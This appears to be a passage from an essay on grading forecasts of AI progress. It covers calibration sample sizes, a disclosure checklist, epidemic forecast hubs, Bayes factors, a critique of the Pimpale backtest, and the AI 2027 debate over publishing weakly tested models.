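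The threshold for calling a method calibrated has to balance two errors: passing a method whose intervals cover too few outcomes and failing one whose intervals are correct. If a method's 80% intervals cover only 60% of outcomes, it has a 4.5% chance of scoring at least 27 hits in 36 forecasts. A method with correct intervals has an 83% chance. A method with 60% coverage would also be unlikely to score six hits in six, but a method with correct intervals would do so only 26% of the time.

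No method for forecasting AI progress a year ahead can be called calibrated any time soon. A single series gives one outcome a year, so it would take 36 years to produce the 36 outcomes needed. Adding benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 would give at most two independent outcomes a year, so it would still take 18 years. Until then, forecasters can publish intervals but should call them untested. Monthly forecasts could reach 36 outcomes in three years, but they would support claims only about the next month.

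### What to disclose

A reader needs five pieces of information to assign a grade. The last column gives them for the small backtest of METR's records from the first section.

| Item | What to report | Entry for the small backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications tried | Every curve, start date, window and error measure, including the discarded ones | Expanding and two-record windows; errors in minutes and in doublings; old and new tasks |
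| Baseline scores | Errors of the baselines on the same outcomes | No change 87 minutes, damped growth 27, average 44, against 31 for constant growth |
| Effective sample size | Number of non-overlapping outcomes, with the assumed correlation | At most 3, at lead times of 51 to 113 days |
| Exact coverage bounds | Hits, total, and the range of coverage they allow | None, because the forecasts were single numbers |
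| Data versions | The data as they stood at each origin, or a warning that the tester used later versions | METR's January 2026 estimates at every origin, including dates before METR had published any |

If four of five outcomes fall inside a backtest's 80% intervals, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the actual coverage runs from 28% to 99%. Reporting only that 80% of outcomes fell inside the intervals hides this uncertainty.

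By this standard, the constant-growth method in the small backtest is fitted, because it has only three outcomes.

### Existing guidance

Tashman (2000) recommends rolling origins, re-estimating a method's coefficients at each origin, and using several test periods. For forecasting competitions, Tashman recommends groups of series that are similar within each group and different between groups. This supports repeating a backtest on several kinds of AI data, such as compute, revenue and benchmark scores, because ten similar coding benchmarks would form a single group. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, notes that most practitioners prefer an expanding window when series are short, because it uses all past data.

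*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that data can leak from the future through preparation steps such as smoothing and normalisation. The Epoch Capabilities Index has this problem because Epoch AI fits all the scores at once, so the results of models from 2026 can change the value for a model from 2024. If a tester downloads today's index and hides the last two years, the results from those years still influence the earlier values.

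These recommendations cover how to run a test but not how strong a claim the result supports. Epidemiologists have gone further on reporting. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents a 19-item checklist called EPIFORGE 2020. A panel of 46 people scored draft items from 1 to 10 in three rounds of email, and items averaging at least 8 went straight into the list.

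Researchers who follow the checklist state whether they made a forecast before or after the outcome, report how many models they considered at each stage of validation, compare the results with a baseline where possible, and justify the lead time. Pollett and colleagues also encourage time-stamped versions of the results, partly so that readers can verify that a forecast came before the outcome. They intend the checklist as a guide to reporting, not forecasting, and it has no minimum sample size.

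Costa proposes a "forecast packet" for AI in particular. It has six items:

1. the target, the population it refers to, and the exact quantity that the forecaster estimates;
2. the benchmark, its version, the history of its tasks, and the function that links its scores to those of other versions;
3. the exact AI model, its scaffold and tools, the judge that scores it, and the computing budget it may spend on answers;
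4. the observations that connect the predictor to the outcome, and a model of why others are missing;
5. the sources, how far they depend on one another, and any independent replications;
6. a frozen backtest protocol, with proper scoring rules or interval coverage after changes in measurement.

The packet covers measurement far more thoroughly than the disclosure list above. Readers would have learned from the second item that METR's new tasks stretch the scale, and the third would explain why the same AI model can get very different scores with different scaffolds. But the six items do not include a baseline or the number of versions tried, so a forecaster could complete the packet for a method that does worse than a forecast of no change. Costa's packet and the graded standard therefore work best together, because the packet shows what the forecast is about and the grade shows how far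 to trust the method.

Costa asks forecasters to make clear where extrapolation begins, which is also the purpose of the "if" in a fitted claim. He does not ask them to wait for perfect measurement.

### Forecast hubs

Epidemic forecasters already have forecast hubs, which produce the evidence needed for the two highest grades. A hub collects forecasts from many teams in a fixed format before the outcomes are known, then scores them all against a common baseline. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started one for COVID-19 in April 2020.

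*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 methods for forecasting weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. The baseline repeated the latest week's number and based its intervals on past weekly changes. Eighteen methods scored better than the baseline. The best was the hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible submissions. It had 39% less error than the baseline and beat it in every state. Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

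Only three of the 28 methods had 95% intervals that covered at least 90% of outcomes. The baseline, which forecast no change, had intervals that covered 88%, more than those of 24 other methods. Ranking by coverage alone would have put it near the top, so the proposed standard requires a method to beat baselines before it can count as calibrated. The hub's records contained 556,050 predictions, but Cramer and colleagues found rigorous comparisons difficult because errors were correlated across weeks, places and targets.

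The hub also withdrew forecasts at lead times where they had failed. In September 2021 it dropped case forecasts more than one week ahead and hospital forecasts more than 14 days ahead from its main ensemble, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

The case forecasts were unreliable in a surge, even one week ahead. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, report that the ensemble's one-week 95% intervals covered less than half of the outcomes for states and territories in November 2020. After similar failures in later surges, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported case counts fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every lead time.

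Experience with case forecasts suggests that testers should recalculate a method's grade after every outcome, because a method can earn a good grade while a trend is steady and lose it when the trend changes. The arrival of reasoning models may have changed the trend in AI progress, as a surge does in case counts.

Setting up a hub has become easier. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that checks the format of submissions, combines them and scores them. Nearly two dozen hubs use it. Every month, a hub for AI forecasts could collect predictions of METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a few benchmarks, and publish the simple baselines alongside them. The outcomes would still be correlated, but the hub would record every forecast, including the failures.

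### What a weak record is worth

A small sample that can't earn a grade still carries some information, which a Bayes factor measures. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Suppose four out of five outcomes fall inside a method's 80% intervals. If the actual coverage is 80%, this has a probability of 41%. If it is 50%, the probability is 16%:

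$$\frac{5\times 0.8^4\times 0.2}{5\times 0.5^5}=\frac{0.410}{0.156}\approx 2.6$$

A record of four hits in five favours 80% coverage over 50% coverage by about 2.6 to 1. A significance test would not reject 50% coverage, because intervals with that coverage would score at least four hits in five 19% of the time.

Each hit multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each miss by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The resulting probability also depends on the reader's prior. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should give 80% coverage a probability of 72%, while a sceptic who started at 20% should move to 40%.

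The factor depends on the two hypotheses it compares. Against an alternative of 60% coverage instead of 50%, the same record favours 80% by only 1.6 to 1. Correlation between the outcomes also weakens the evidence. If the five outcomes carry as much information as two independent ones, a rough correction raises the original factor against 50% to the power of 2/5, which gives about 1.5 to 1.

Bayes factors from independent records multiply. Three independent years, each with four of five outcomes inside the forecast intervals, would together favour 80% coverage over 50% by 18 to 1. Multiplying the factors is valid only if forecasters also publish their bad years. A method with correct 80% intervals needs about 16 independent outcomes, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against 50% coverage.

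### Grading the Pimpale backtest

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues fitted straight lines to frontier models' Elo ratings and PC-1 scores. The lines fit closely, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91 in every case. In the abstract, they call their chosen approach "validated", which is a stronger claim than the backtest supported.

The backtest had three forecast origins, each with a test window covering six benchmarks. If the benchmarks' results within each window had a correlation of 0.5, the backtest provided about five independent outcomes, just enough for the tested grade. But the researchers compared six methods, which raises the requirement to seven straight wins. They included no simple baseline, and the chosen method's error was within the range of a no-change forecast. Even a perfect result would have been evidence only for lead times of two or three months.

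The researchers fit PC-1 only to data from before each origin and left out the benchmark they were predicting. But MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024, so nobody could have forecast its scores in January of that year, when the first test window began. The paper also gives two versions of its forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The abstract gives 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best one, but the list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. The result was 80.9%, so the best-scaffold error is about 6 points or 4, depending on the version. A time-stamped file of forecasts would have settled which version to score.

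The method still counted only as fitted once the outcomes were known. It beat a forecast of no change on all three benchmarks, this time in a live forecast made eleven months ahead. But three wins are fewer than five, they came from a single year, and a forecast of no change is a weak baseline.

The wins are weak evidence. If a useful method beats the baseline 75% of the time and a useless one 50%, each independent win multiplies the odds that the method is useful by 1.5, so three wins raise even odds to about 3.4 to 1. If the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.5, the three outcomes count as only 1.5 independent ones, and the odds fall to about 1.8 to 1. The large miss on RE-Bench doesn't lower these odds, because they don't depend on the size of errors.

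A better test is already possible, because Pimpale and colleagues published their code. A tester could use the February 2025 version of the method, unchanged, to forecast the seven three-month windows since then. The researchers could not have tuned the method to those outcomes. If it beat the average of the growth baselines in all seven windows, it would count as a tested method for forecasts three months ahead.

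### Should forecasters publish weakly tested methods?

Some decisions can't wait until 2029 for a fifth live outcome, and they don't have to, because the grades restrict only what forecasters may claim. Suppose that in November 2025 a developer had to decide whether to start a year of work on safeguards for AI models with a 24-hour time horizon. Three of the four simple baselines put the time horizon above 24 hours by November 2026. If being late is ten times as bad as preparing needlessly, the developer should start when the chance of needing the safeguards exceeds 1 in 11. The baselines alone justified starting, and a better method would hardly have changed the decision.

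Decisions that depend on which forecast is right are harder. The same baselines gave forecasts from 18 to about 4,400 hours for November 2028, and no backtest available now can narrow that range much. Planners can often make such a decision in steps and revise it each year, but some choices can't be divided, such as whether to spend several years training for a career in AI policy. People facing those choices have to weigh the stakes against rough probabilities, and weak evidence is useful for that as long as they don't mistake it for strong evidence.

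The AI 2027 team makes a broader case for publishing. They argue that people without a model have only their intuition, and that combining intuition with a flawed model is better. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the future of AI, even if they refuse to put a number on it. Publication also let outsiders find errors in the AI 2027 model, and the team paid two critics $500 each for doing so.

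The argument for publishing is sound, but it leaves out simple baselines, which are also an alternative to intuition and take an afternoon to compute. There is little evidence that formal models improve on judgement, since Pimpale and colleagues' extrapolation did no better overall than the AI Digest survey in 2025. A complex model can therefore be worth publishing even if it is no more useful than a baseline, and the paper should report results for both.

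AI 2027 also argues against relying too much on how well a model reproduces the past, because METR's series is a single noisy trend built from several sets of tasks. That is a good reason not to reject a model for missing a few early points, and an equally good reason not to favor one for matching them.

titotal's worry is that weak models mislead people when they come with precise numbers and professional graphs. According to titotal, a casual reader could take the AI 2027 forecast for a rigorous extrapolation, and some people had based life decisions on it. titotal wanted a model to have either strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone acted on it, and declined to offer a rival forecast because precise dates would only encourage overconfidence.

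*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the scrutiny but argues that titotal's demand for a close match with past data goes too far in several places. People who acted only on validated models would have to ignore every long-range forecast of AI, and carrying on as before is also a bet on how AI will develop. titotal advises preferring plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, which does not require ignoring the forecasts.

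The worry about presentation is harder to answer, because caveats tend to get lost when a number spreads. titotal points out that 2027 was not the median forecast of any of the scenario's authors, though it was in the title. A grade in an appendix would not have helped much. The remedy is to put the condition in the headline claim, for example "if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI companies will have superhuman coders by 2027". Readers can then see that the date depends on the 10% figure and ask what evidence supports that figure.
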